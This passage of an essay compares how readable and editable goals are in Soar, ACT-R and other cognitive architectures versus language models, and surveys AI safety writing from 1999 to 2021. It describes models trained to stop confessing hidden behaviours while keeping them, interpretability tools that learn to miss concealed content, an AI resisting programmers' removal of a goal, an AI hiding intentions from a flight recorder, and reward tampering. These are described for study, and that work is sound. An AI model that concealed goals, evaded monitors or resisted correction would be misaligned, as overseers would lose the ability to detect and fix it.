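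A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers often study a simplified stand-in for the model, and that failing to find a "deception circuit" in the stand-in does not show that the model lacks one. The reading tool may also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read (2026)* tests language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. After further training on models that concealed a particular word, these readers could become unable to detect that word. Language models have no equivalent of the search available in Soar, where finding that no rule tests an entry is strong evidence that the entry does nothing.

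### Changing a goal or a belief

An engineer who deletes a hand-written Soar rule can usually predict which situations the deletion will affect. The nearest equivalents for a language model are steering, which alters activations while the model runs, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training.

Steering lasts only while someone applies it, but it can be quite specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number after telling it that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text explanation of an activation, converted the original and edited explanations back into activations, and added the difference at a single point in the prompt. The model gave odd numbers much more often. But the original behaviour was sensitive to small details, and the experiment did not seem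 to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

An edit can also leave other routes to the same behaviour in place. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the reward-pleasing model for the best soup ingredient, it answered "chocolate". Most of the influence towards that word bypassed the reward-model features, because training had linked cooking in general directly to chocolate. Suppressing the features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but the direct link remained. Soar has a similar problem when a chunk remains after an engineer deletes the rule that produced it, but the engineer can print the chunk and delete it too.

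The effects of fine-tuning last, but they are harder to predict. Marks and colleagues trained a model on 47 biases, which made it act on others too. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess to hidden behaviours, the models confessed much less often but kept the behaviours. A developer who relied on the models' statements could have concluded that the behaviours were gone.

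The Jacobian lens can be used to partly check what fine-tuning has done. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens's readout. Suppressing the patterns corresponding to these words largely reversed the improvement, which is good evidence that the training worked through them.

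### Learned models on the five tests

| Test | Soar and ACT-R | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Yes, though learned rules can be long | Some states, with special tools and some false readings |
| Operative | Yes, and engineers can trace the rules involved | Yes, for states that researchers have altered and tested |
| Complete | No, because learned numbers and chance also affect choices | No, because most activity has no readable description |
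| Durable | Partly, if someone checks what the system learns | Little evidence |
| Editable | Yes for single rules, but learned rules may preserve the old effect | Partly, with side effects that are hard to predict |

Both columns have a "no" for completeness, but the gap is much larger for language models. An overseer of Soar or ACT-R can print the missing numbers, and a model checker can consider every choice those numbers might lead to. For a language model, nobody knows how much of what matters is missing. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence of its safety.

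Durability has been studied the least. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so durability matters mainly when developers retrain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool carried over well from one version of a model to another, but they did not study this carefully.

The table compares systems with very different abilities. The language models in these experiments can fix bugs in real software, answer difficult chemistry questions and write in many languages, while most of the evidence for the architectures comes from small programs. The small size of those programs may therefore explain the architectures' better scores as much as their use of symbols does.

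Small learned models would make a fairer comparison. Researchers have trained one-layer networks to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 makes 2. According to Lindsey and colleagues, one group found that these networks represent numbers as points on a circle, a second proposed an algorithm that uses the circle, and a third proposed a different algorithm for some versions of the network. People can therefore learn a lot about a network that does one small job, but it took three research teams to work out what a programmer could have written in a few readable rules.

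## How safety writing took up explicit goal systems and left them

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's early designs for a safe AI, programmers would write the goal system themselves, so they would not have to search a trained network for its goals. He and a few people trying to build general AI spent years on the question of what form a machine's goals should take, which also matters for Soar and ACT-R.

### 1999: a goal with nothing behind it

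In *Comparative AI disasters*, posted to a mailing list on 26 February 1999, Yudkowsky imagined two AIs with the same basic design that differed only in how they held their goals.

He attributed the first AI to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its programmers gave it a goal token for "maximize joy" at startup. A token is a named symbol, like an entry in Soar's working memory. Goals had slots for their justifications, but this goal's slots were empty. The second AI, his own, had an interim goal system, which treated a goal as a hypothesis that needed reasons. Both AIs also had precautions such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans". The second AI held these as rules of thumb with reasons attached, while the first held them as certainties, in the form of more unexplained goals or special-purpose code.

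At first the two AIs would make nearly the same choices. Their choices would diverge once they started redesigning themselves, and Yudkowsky expected the goal system to be one of the first parts they replaced. He had realised that same day that his design didn't need a goal system. He now saw a goal as a way of caching a decision, or storing reasoning so that the system doesn't have to repeat it in every situation. The second AI could translate its goals into a new format because it knew what they were for, but the first might drop its unexplained goal as a leftover from a bad design.

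This kind of caching resembles chunking in Soar, but Yudkowsky's imagined redesign goes further. The system would no longer store its goals in a separate place, so an overseer could not inspect them by looking for a goal token.

He preferred the second AI partly because its goals were spread through its knowledge and methods of reasoning, so a goal could recover if its visible form were destroyed. This protects a good goal from accidents, but it would also protect a bad goal from an overseer who tried to delete it.

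### 2001: subgoals as beliefs

Despite these doubts, Yudkowsky centred his next major work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), on goal systems. It set out how to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, describes its subject as the "design features and cognitive architecture of friendly goal systems". Here "cognitive architecture" means a design on paper, not a running program like Soar.

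Friendliness is the only top-level goal, or "supergoal", in this design. Everything else the AI tries to do is a subgoal, which it pursues only because it expects this to lead to Friendliness. For example, it would improve itself because it predicts that a more capable Friendly AI will do people more good. Yudkowsky calls a goal system "cleanly causal" if a person can describe it entirely in terms of decisions, supergoals and beliefs. In such a system, a subgoal is a belief that one event leads to another, and an event is desirable only to the extent that it leads to the supergoal.

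Suppose a warehouse robot of this kind has on-time delivery as its supergoal. It believes that a full battery usually leads to on-time delivery, so it makes a full battery a subgoal. It also knows that charging at the far dock fills the battery, but the dock is so distant that a robot charging there is always late. A simple chain of subgoals would send the robot there anyway. A cleanly causal robot would not make charging there a subgoal, because filling the battery that way never leads to on-time delivery.

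This would give an overseer less to check. Charging can't compete with delivery as a goal, because the robot pursues charging only as a means of delivering on time. If it learns that charging doesn't help, it drops that goal.

The drawback is that programmers can't change a subgoal by itself, because the AI would derive the old one again from its beliefs. If they want a behaviour whose purpose the AI can't yet see, they have to supply the missing belief that the behaviour serves one of its goals. Yudkowsky warned programmers never to take the shortcut of making one of their own subgoals a supergoal for the AI.

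Changing the supergoals can be harder still. Suppose an AI has three supergoals, regards them as correct by definition, and learns that its programmers want to remove the third. It predicts that it will later pursue all three if it stops the programmers, but only two if it lets them go ahead. Judged by its current goals, stopping them is better. Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoals. It would treat them as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, so a correction from the programmers could be useful evidence.

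The example shows that a goal can be readable and drive behaviour, yet be hard to edit because the system resists. The air-taxi copilot doesn't raise this problem, because it doesn't reason about what engineers might do to its rules.

Yudkowsky wrote that the theory of intelligence behind the book was neither "classical AI" nor neural networks, and he warned readers not to take his diagrams too literally. A box labelled "Fulfill user requests" could stand for a complex of memories and abstracted experiences rather than a single named token. So he specified how goals should depend on one another, but not a format in which an overseer could read them.

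### A flight recorder for thoughts

Yudkowsky also worried about an AI that stops being Friendly and hides the change. If nobody notices its intention to hide, its goal system might look normal from then on.

His proposed "flight recorder" would let engineers look for that moment afterward. If the hardware is deterministic and the recorder logs every input with its exact timing, engineers can rerun the AI and reconstruct its state at any past instant. They then have unlimited time to search for a thought such as "I shall now obscure my intentions". To escape detection, the AI would have to hide its thoughts from both current analysis tools and any that people might invent later.

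Verifying an AI's entire history would be very expensive, because engineers would need as much computing power as the AI had used since it first ran. They would also have to develop their analysis tools without its help. Yudkowsky thought the recorder would reduce anxiety far more than risk, but that a very well-funded project should still have one.

He suggested a "poor man's flight recorder" for everyone else. Part of the AI would write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to a tamper-proof record. This works only if the wish to hide something shows up at the summary's level of detail, a person can recognise it there, and the AI records it before it can hide anything.

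The full recorder would work on any deterministic program, including a neural network, but someone would still have to interpret what it recovered. The version that uses fewer resources needs an AI that can report its own thoughts. Soar's episodic memory is a partial example, but it would not record a plan to deceive that the agent worked out in a substate.

### 2002: a mind made of parts

Yudkowsky (2002) turned from goals to the rest of the mind in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. The paper described intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised, interdependent parts, with five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Its scope is similar to that of the work on Soar and ACT-R.

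Yudkowsky grouped production systems with theorem proving and expert systems as "standalone algorithms". He thought such tools had become popular because people could use them without building the rest of a mind. This description fits a bare production system, but not a full architecture such as Soar.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that AI researchers gave programs symbols, such as a "hamburger" token, without any of the sensory experience behind the human concept. He compared this to an imagined group of researchers who don't know how computers add and try to store every sum as a separate fact. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, they would need 2³² × 2³² entries, about 18 billion billion, although a computer can add any such pair with a few rules for combining bits. He admitted that the comparison was partly unfair, since a reader could at least work out from regularities in the table of sums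 that it was about addition. The program's tokens would be unrecognisable if they were given random names, a point he returned to in "Truly Part Of You".

Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, had a different objection. In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) agreed that an AI's values would form a hierarchy, with basic values above the ones derived from them. But he believed that complex minds naturally put their most abstract values at the top, and "be good to humans" seemed to him too concrete for that. He thought an AI that started with this value at the top would probably overturn the arrangement as it modified itself. He was also sceptical of fixed moral rules, because an AI might delete them or reinterpret their wording.

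Yudkowsky argued that an AI with Friendliness as its top goal would choose changes to itself that served Friendliness. Goertzel thought the goal was still extremely likely to change. He acknowledged that nobody had a framework for estimating that probability, and that his theory of how minds organise themselves was only a hypothesis. Neither man could test his view because there was no general AI to experiment on.

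### 2010–2012: LIDA and OpenCog

People who worked on architectures described in more detail how an agent might weigh right and wrong. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) bases its model on LIDA, an architecture Franklin's team developed. In LIDA, groups of small processes compete for attention, and the system broadcasts the winning group's information to all its other parts. LIDA selects an action in every cycle, about five to ten times a second, and harder decisions take many cycles.

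One of their examples is an employee who is tempted to copy Photoshop from work onto a home computer. In LIDA, the decision would go roughly like this:

1. A "proposer" process brings up the idea of copying the program, and a timer starts.
2. The idea cues the rule "thou shalt not steal" from long-term memory. An "objector" uses it to object, which stops and resets the timer.
3. A "supporter" points out that the copy would be useful for company work, and the timer starts again.
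4. If the timer runs out before another objection, the agent will probably copy the program.

An overseer with access to this exchange could see which rule an objection relied on. But the outcome also depends on the strength of each process and the length of the timer. Each process weakens whenever it wins attention, and the timer gets slightly shorter each time it restarts, which makes endless debate less likely. A strong proposal can therefore outlast a weak objection, and a deadline can force a decision before the agent has dealt with every objection. So someone who found the rule against stealing in LIDA's memory couldn't be sure that the agent would obey it.

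The debate can also disappear with practice. If the agent often applies the rule to software, it can learn to recognise unlicensed copying as something to avoid, so the proposal no longer comes up. As with chunking in Soar, this leaves no deliberation to watch.

Much of this was still only a design. For example, Wallach and colleagues had not implemented the process that would step in when a debate went on too long. They described LIDA as morally neutral, so its behaviour would depend on what it learned. They compared it with other architectures, including ACT-R, and observed that research on general AI and research on moral machines had barely overlapped. What overlap there was mainly concerned Friendly AI.

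Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anyone could guarantee that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would behave well, so they proposed ways to make good behaviour more likely. Several of these involve raising and teaching the AGI, such as matching ethical lessons to its stage of development and staying closely involved when it first improves itself. Another is to develop advanced AGI sooner, before less careful groups can do it by brute force.

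Their third proposal is to give the system explicit top goals, from which it derives subgoals. They thought this would be safer than copying human motivation, since people drop their goals, pursue conflicting ones and sometimes misunderstand what they are pursuing. But they warned that other processes in the system might still make it act against its explicit goals. Their own system, OpenCog, had implicit goals, in the form of habitual patterns of activity, as well as the explicit ones that Goertzel described to Stuart Armstrong. An overseer who read only the explicit goals would therefore have had an incomplete account of the system's goals.

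They suggested making a goal stable by embedding it in a network of related concepts, which might have a similar influence even if the goal itself were gone. Yudkowsky had praised much the same property in 1999. In both cases, it makes a goal harder for an overseer to remove.

The characters in OpenCog's virtual-world experiments had modest goals: to keep up their energy, make their surroundings more predictable and seek company. Goertzel and Pitt were mainly trying to understand how such goals interact, and had not chosen them to promote friendliness.

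### 2013: is logic more transparent?

MIRI's 2013 essay *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* begins with what it calls a common view, that testing a system from the outside provides some confidence that it will behave well, but people can check it in more ways if they can also see how it works. On this view, logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones such as neural networks, but less widely used.

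MIRI quoted several researchers in support of this view. In 1977, the philosopher Margaret Boden wanted programs to be intelligible and explicit so that people could stay in control of them. In 1988, Galliers argued that writing an agent's properties as logical axioms lets people examine them, whereas in ordinary code they are often implicit in the system as a whole. MIRI also acknowledged that formal proofs are time-consuming and only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee hazards.

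If the common view is right, people who want safe AI could invest more in transparent methods and in making opaque ones clearer. Soar and ACT-R would have been natural candidates, but MIRI named neither. It examined machine learning, evolutionary algorithms and logical methods, and the two architectures don't fit neatly into any of these because their rules are not logical axioms and they also learn.

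MIRI then questioned whether the common view holds for large systems. A logic-based system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayes net (a network of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but that may not hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. A person can at least query a Bayes net for the probability it assigns to something, which may not be possible with a logic-based system.

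MIRI gave no evidence on that comparison. Dispatcher-Soar had provided some evidence on size alone in 1992. The point about asking for beliefs applies less to Soar than to a system that has to work out a long proof before anyone knows what follows from its axioms. In Soar, a person can look up a current belief in working memory no matter how many rules the agent has.

Another doubt was whether the label "logic-based" predicts transparency at all, since programmers can express the same probabilistic model in logic or as a Bayes net. MIRI added that a Bayes net with hundreds of nodes that don't match human concepts may be no clearer than a large neural network.

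Finally, MIRI asked how much a system's transparency depends on the tools people use to inspect it. It had already cited a 2011 technique for identifying the visual features a sparse autoencoder had learned. At that time, the autoencoder was the system being inspected, not a tool for inspecting another model.

### 2014: problems for almost any AI

MIRI's 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, was deliberately independent of any particular AI design. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted to study problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

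Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain why theory should come first. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could not play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of all possible moves. A full search is impractical, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence before people had to judge the safety of real systems, so their plan did not start with studying an existing architecture.

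The agenda described program verification as "absolutely crucial" but left it out, mainly because many researchers were already working on it. It therefore excluded the kind of work that later produced the proofs about Soar and ACT-R agents.

Some of the problems Soares and Fallenstein describe would still affect an agent with explicit goals. Suppose programmers give an AI the goal of making diamond, defined as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the AI comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, it needs a way to identify diamond in the new model. They call this the ontology identification problem. An overseer could find the goal unchanged in memory even though the AI no longer connected it to the right things in the world.

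They also doubted that people could write down good goals, calling it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to put the operators' full intentions into machine-readable form. An AI could instead learn values from examples, much as programs learn to recognise cats, but it might learn the wrong ones. If it saw many happy people labelled as good, it might conclude that people value human-shaped objects that imitate happiness.

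Yudkowsky had proposed in 2001 that an AI be uncertain about its values, so that its supergoals could be corrected. This did not seem enough to Soares and Fallenstein. An uncertain agent could learn about its values, but it would still have an incentive to resist changes to its framework for handling that uncertainty, even if the framework was flawed. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this problem. According to the Alignment Forum, *Creating Friendly AI* included a further mechanism meant to let the AI notice errors in the basic design of its goal system. Soares and Fallenstein cited four other works that Yudkowsky wrote alone, but not that one, and they didn't assess the mechanism.

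Neither Soar nor ACT-R appears in the agenda, its references, the 1999 post or the 2013 essay. These three texts by Yudkowsky and MIRI are too few to represent the field, but the omission from the 2013 essay is notable because that essay was about which kinds of AI people can inspect.

### 2016: objectives for training

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted problems that researchers could test on current machine learning systems. Using the example of an office-cleaning robot, they asked how to:

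- prevent harmful side effects
- stop the robot from gaming its reward
- supervise it when human checks are infrequent
- let it explore safely
- keep it reliable in places unlike those where it trained.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" limited its discussion to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and supervised learning, in which it learns from examples with known answers. It acknowledged that other kinds of AI exist and said they were likely to have similar problems. That seems right for side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its way, and so could a Soar robot whose explicit goal mentions only the box.

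In this approach, designers express what they want in an objective function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. Training then adjusts the system to score well. Designers can read the formula, but they can't tell from it what goals, if any, the trained system has acquired. Yudkowsky's supergoals and OpenCog's explicit goals, by contrast, were meant to be part of the agent's reasoning.

Amodei and colleagues suggested "goal transparency", in which an observer could easily infer from an agent's actions what it was trying to do. Training would treat the actions as an encoding of the agent's reward function and check that the function could be recovered from them. They proposed this mainly to discourage side effects, which might make the goal harder to decode. An overseer could learn about the goal by watching the agent, without reading its internal states, but would learn nothing about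 a goal the agent had not yet acted on.

Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors, also argued for "prosaic" alignment research, which focuses on AI built with known techniques. But cognitive architectures still appear in writing about safe AI, including Bickley and Torgler's article and *NeuroAI for AI Safety*.

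## Three explanations of the neglect

No one in AI safety appears to have published a decision to pass over Soar and ACT-R. Safety researchers wrote about how they chose their problems, and architecture researchers wrote about what they were trying to build. Any explanation of the neglect has to be inferred from those statements and their dates.

One possibility is that safety theorists wanted results that applied to every capable agent, so the details of any one program seemed irrelevant. Another is that they focused on the most capable systems, which turned out to be learned models. A third is that safety theorists and cognitive architecture researchers may have had different aims, funders and fashions. The doubts that McDermott and Yudkowsky raised about readable labels could have added to any of these.

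### Problems that computing power would not solve

MIRI explained in 2015 that it found research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Its example was the diamond-making AI from its 2014 agenda, this time running on a computer the size of Jupiter. The program would have to:

1. build a model of the world from its sensor data
2. predict what would happen under each possible plan
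3. choose the plan whose predicted outcome contains the most diamond.

Even with that much computing power, the first step is harder than it may look. The computer could test a vast number of possible programs, favour the simplest, and discard any that failed to reproduce its sensor data. But the remaining programs would be black boxes that output predicted sensor readings. Nothing inside them would be labelled "carbon atom", so the computer could not tell how much diamond a predicted future contained.

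This difficulty goes away if the goal is a high score from some outside source, because the score is then one of the readings. People therefore know in principle how to program a score-seeker but not a diamond-maker, although the score-seeker would have an incentive to tamper with the source of its score. MIRI expected that solving problems like the diamond-maker one would make future AI safer whatever its architecture.

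This way of choosing problems leaves out much of what architecture researchers study, which is how a mind with limited memory can act in time. Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's original developers, told MIRI in an interview that he judged Sigma, his later architecture, partly by whether it could run at the speed of human thought (Muehlhauser 2013, *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*). Speed is no longer a problem on a Jupiter-sized computer, so people asking MIRI's question would have no reason to work on it.

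Soar is closer to MIRI's problem than this suggests. MIRI wanted a world model that the system itself could search for diamond, and Soar's rules can already search its working memory for diamonds if a programmer has defined entries for them. But Soar lacks a reliable way to create such entries from raw data and keep them accurate when the agent learns new physics. Theorists could still have used Soar to test partial solutions, such as how an agent should carry over its goal when a programmer replaces its vocabulary. So abstraction explains why theorists didn't need Soar, but not why they made so little use of it as a test bed.

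### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument that learned systems were bound to win comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew it from seventy years of AI research:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Researchers often build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps in the short term and is satisfying to do.
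3. In the long run, those systems stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, because both can make use of much more computation.

He concluded that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries, and leave out what people have already discovered.

Sutton gives examples from several decades. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very deeply. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same pattern followed in Go about twenty years later, though learning from self-play had a bigger role. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on such knowledge even less.

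These are strong examples, but they are all narrow tasks with a clear measure of success, and Sutton picked them to illustrate the lesson. He mentioned neither Soar nor safety. To explain the neglect, his argument needs the further premise that safety research on a kind of AI that hardly anyone will use does little good.

The lesson also applies to some parts of an architecture more than others. Soar's hand-written rules are what Sutton warned about. Its look-ahead is a form of search, and chunking is a form of learning, so the fixed machinery seems closer to what he recommended. But a faster computer would only produce chunks sooner, and these would teach the agent little that its rules didn't already imply. ACT-R is a different case because it is meant to model people, and a chess program that searches millions of positions is a worse theory of how people play than an ACT-R model, even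 though it plays better.

### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016, Paul Christiano made an argument that was directly about safety. By "prosaic" AGI, he meant a system that could replicate human behaviour and that people could build without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. In outline:

1. There is a reasonable chance, above 10 per cent, that people will build prosaic AGI.
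2. Nobody knows how to align it, and building it would not necessarily teach them how.
3. Researchers can start now, because the existing proposals for alignment depend little on details that are still unknown.
4. The work would probably also help with other kinds of AGI, which are likely to share many of the same techniques.
5. Prosaic AGI should therefore probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

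He also gave more weight to the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon. He guessed that an hour of alignment work might matter about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as it would if AI arrived later. Even if the chance of early arrival were only 20 per cent, the early case would have a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the later case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early case would account for about 71 per cent of the total. AI that arrives early is more likely to be built with existing techniques.

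Christiano thought an agreement to avoid the problem by using only weaker, controllable systems would be precarious, because anyone who broke it could gain an economic advantage. The same would be true of an agreement to use only agents with readable goals, if those agents were less capable. Even if a Soar agent were perfectly safe, a competitor could still deploy an unsafe learned one.

This is a good argument for focusing most alignment research on learned models, and it doesn't require confidence that other approaches will fail. But it leaves room for some work on cognitive architectures. Soar met one of Christiano's conditions, since researchers could already run and study it, though by 2016 there was little reason to expect it to scale up to general intelligence.

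### How big the gap was

The Soar community had real successes. In the 1990s, TacAir-Soar flew simulated military aircraft with more than 8,000 rules, which its developers took from experts and military doctrine. People considered its behaviour human-like, and it used only information that a pilot would have had. But the rules had to be written by hand and were specific to flying.

Learning was much weaker, at least according to *30th Soar workshop*, a 2010 report on LessWrong, a forum where people often discussed AI risk. One student had tried several ways to get Soar to learn *Infinite Mario*, a platform game, from rewards. The reporter got the impression that a smart graduate student could work on this for about a year and still end up with an agent that played substantially worse than a hand-coded one.

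Soar's reinforcement learning was then "tabular", meaning it stored a separate estimate for each combination of situation and action. A game with 20 yes-or-no features has 2²⁰ situations, or about a million, and what the agent learns in one doesn't carry over to the rest. A programmer can write rules that ignore some of the features, but then the programmer decides which situations the agent treats as similar. A neural network learns many of those similarities itself.

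Atari games allow a rough comparison. A Soar agent presented at the workshop had learned to play *Frogger* and two other Atari games, using a mental imagery extension. In 2015, DeepMind published a single network design that had learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, and played more than half of them about as well as a professional games tester or better. Soar learned a few games first, but the network needed far less human help to move from one game to the next.

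Another common complaint about cognitive architectures is that separate models don't combine. A hundred psychologists might each build an ACT-R model of a different task, but merging these into one agent that can do all hundred tasks is a hard problem of its own. The combined model of driving and dialling a phone shows that merging is possible on a small scale.

### Would more money have made architectures competitive?

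There is a reasonable case that cognitive architectures would have made more progress with more funding. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* rated Soar and ACT-R as medium-sized projects, and DeepMind and OpenAI as two of the four large ones. The largest projects had more than 100 full-time staff and extensive computing resources. Neural networks also looked unpromising for long periods before they had enough data and computing power, so a weak record on a small budget doesn't prove that an approach is hopeless.

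Rosenbloom also described institutional obstacles. He had little success publishing work on Sigma at traditional AI conferences, where his criteria for progress were not generally accepted. Those criteria also fitted badly with the US National Science Foundation's usual funding model, though other funders were enthusiastic. On this view, architectures stayed weak partly because the field rewarded measurable progress on well-defined tasks, which attempts to build a whole mind rarely produce.

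The case against is that even a million rules, or ten million, might not be enough. Suppose a person can write and test ten rules a day and works 220 days a year. A million rules would take about 450 person-years. If half of them needed changing every year, as XCON's did, maintenance alone would occupy about 230 people. A large technology company could afford this, so cost isn't the decisive objection.

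Cyc is the nearest thing to an experiment on this question. Since 1984 the project has collected millions of hand-written statements of common-sense knowledge, but it hasn't produced a general system that rivals today's language models. Cyc is a knowledge base and reasoning system, not an architecture like Soar, so its record is better evidence about hand-written knowledge than about Soar's machinery. Funding alone wasn't enough for other approaches either. Besides Cyc, Fitzgerald and colleagues rated only two projects as large, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Both simulated brains, and neither became a competitor to OpenAI or DeepMind.

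Money could instead have gone into better learning, which seems more promising. Rosenbloom was already moving in that direction. He told Muehlhauser that early versions of Soar lacked the capability to unify all of cognition, and he based Sigma on graphical models, which include Bayes nets and can handle probabilities and signals as well as symbols. But a well-funded Soar might then have become competitive by relying more on learned numbers, which would have made it more like its competitors.

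More money would probably have produced better architectures, but probably not one that was both competitive and as easy to read as a small hand-written agent. But safety researchers didn't necessarily need a competitive system. A modest grant could have paid for the missing comparison between symbolic and learned systems that do the same job.

### Separate aims

Safety researchers and architecture researchers did know about each other. Besides the interview with Rosenbloom, the two groups had some members in common. The *Cognitive Architecture* page of USC's Institute for Creative Technologies lists two 2014 papers on Sigma co-authored by A. Demski, almost certainly Abram Demski, who later worked on the theory of agents at MIRI.

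But this contact didn't lead to a discussion of inspection. Muehlhauser asked Rosenbloom what he had learned from Soar, how Sigma compared with other architectures and what the social consequences of AGI might be, but not whether explicit goals would make an AGI easier to control, although MIRI published its essay on transparency in the same year. Rosenbloom said he had no particular expertise on the social consequences. He questioned whether superhuman general intelligence was possible, and he thought that keeping machines with human-level intelligence in permanent subjection would be a new form of slavery. Someone with that view would not necessarily see readable goals as an advantage.

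The workshop report shows a similar mismatch from the other side. Its author attended partly to find out why AI researchers generally thought their work was safe, and saw no work on the self-modifying or self-improving agents that many people on LessWrong feared. The author considered Soar less risky than package managers, the programs that install and update other software, because economic pressure to make package managers more capable would be harder to control.

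This was a friendly witness, who was already sceptical of the idea that AI research is riskier than ordinary software development and who admitted to being inexperienced with Soar. But the reasoning is specific enough to assess. The author had connected Soar to *Rogue*, a game from which a player can open a command line on the computer, and gave three reasons for thinking the experiment was safe:

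- People rarely achieve something very difficult by accident, and self-improving AGI would be very difficult.
- The agent's surprises stayed within limits. It might walk in a straight line when it was supposed to wander, but it never pressed the key that opens the command line.
- A runaway increase in intelligence would require a feedback loop, and the agent wasn't learning or writing programs.

All three reasons support the view that Soar was safe in 2010, but they depend on the agent being weak or limited, not on its goals being readable. Someone who accepted them would have had little reason to worry about Soar or to study it as a model for controlling more powerful AI.

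Some workshop participants were interested in predictable behaviour. The report mentions concern about building trustworthy agents that would follow the military's rules of engagement, and gives Scott Wallace's research as an example. This was safety research in the ordinary sense, but it was about whether an agent would follow its instructions in a simulation or a battle, not whether a far more capable agent would resist correction.

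### Military funding and the surveys

Military funding may have contributed to the difference in aims. The Office of Naval Research has funded ACT-R, and SoarTech, a company that grew out of the Soar project, lists research laboratories of the US Air Force, Army and Navy among its customers. An anonymous commenter on the workshop report, who had studied Soar 18 years earlier, claimed that its military funders wanted untrained staff to be able to build simulations with it, so they cared more about making it easy to use than about making it smarter. A single comment is weak evidence. At least one military-funded Soar project did aim to make the architecture easier to use and more widely available, but that doesn't show what the funders wanted overall.

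Fitzgerald and colleagues instead inferred from their survey that researchers and their institutions, rather than militaries, mainly set the goals of projects with military connections. Eight of the nine projects they found with these connections stated intellectual goals, such as understanding the mind.

Their survey also recorded how much each project dealt with safety, and they could not identify any position for Soar or ACT-R. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) had already found that academic projects were less likely than corporate ones to be active on safety.

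The 2020 figures support this explanation only modestly. Fitzgerald and colleagues found active or moderate engagement with safety in 5 of 13 purely academic projects (38 per cent) and 19 of 42 purely corporate ones (45 per cent). The difference by goal was larger, with 4 of 11 purely intellectual projects engaged and 11 of 20 purely humanitarian ones, but these groups are small. More than half of all 72 projects had no identifiable position on safety, so Soar and ACT-R were not unusual. Some academic architecture projects were active on safety, including AERA at Reykjavik University, whose developers argued that certain design principles would make a self-improving AGI safe. Separate communities can therefore explain why Soar's and ACT-R's developers wrote little about AGI risk, but working on an academic architecture didn't prevent researchers from addressing it.

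### Fashion in machine learning

*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) argues that fashion limits which solutions people consider. The paper uses "cognitive architecture" broadly, to mean the connected parts of anything that perceives, decides and acts, including a company or a government. Its argument is therefore about older AI techniques in general, not Soar in particular.

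The main example is an AI that chooses advertisements to maximise profit but has to obey the law. Holtman proposed handling this as a company with a legal compliance officer would:

1. List all the possible actions.
2. Use an expert system, with the relevant laws written as rules, to remove the illegal ones.
3. Estimate the profit from each remaining action.
4. Choose the most profitable.

Suppose a system is choosing which advertisement to show a child. One for gambling would earn 9 cents, one for shoes 5 cents, and one for books 3 cents. A rule against showing gambling advertisements to minors excludes the gambling one, so the system shows the one for shoes. It would make the same choice if the gambling advertisement paid 900 cents, because the rule applies before the system compares profits.

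Holtman expected that a machine learning researcher who heard this problem would probably propose a research project on training a language system to turn laws into rules automatically, instead of suggesting an expert system. Since nobody had solved the problem of automatic translation, the discussion could end with the conclusion that lawful AI wasn't yet possible, although an older technique could already do a useful version of it.

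Holtman attributed part of the neglect to careers. In much of computing, one team works out what a system should do, which means dealing with people who want incompatible things, and another team builds it. Machine learning researchers can stay on the building side, because someone else supplies the objective and a benchmark measures how well a system meets it. Writing rules by hand from a legal department's list is also unglamorous.

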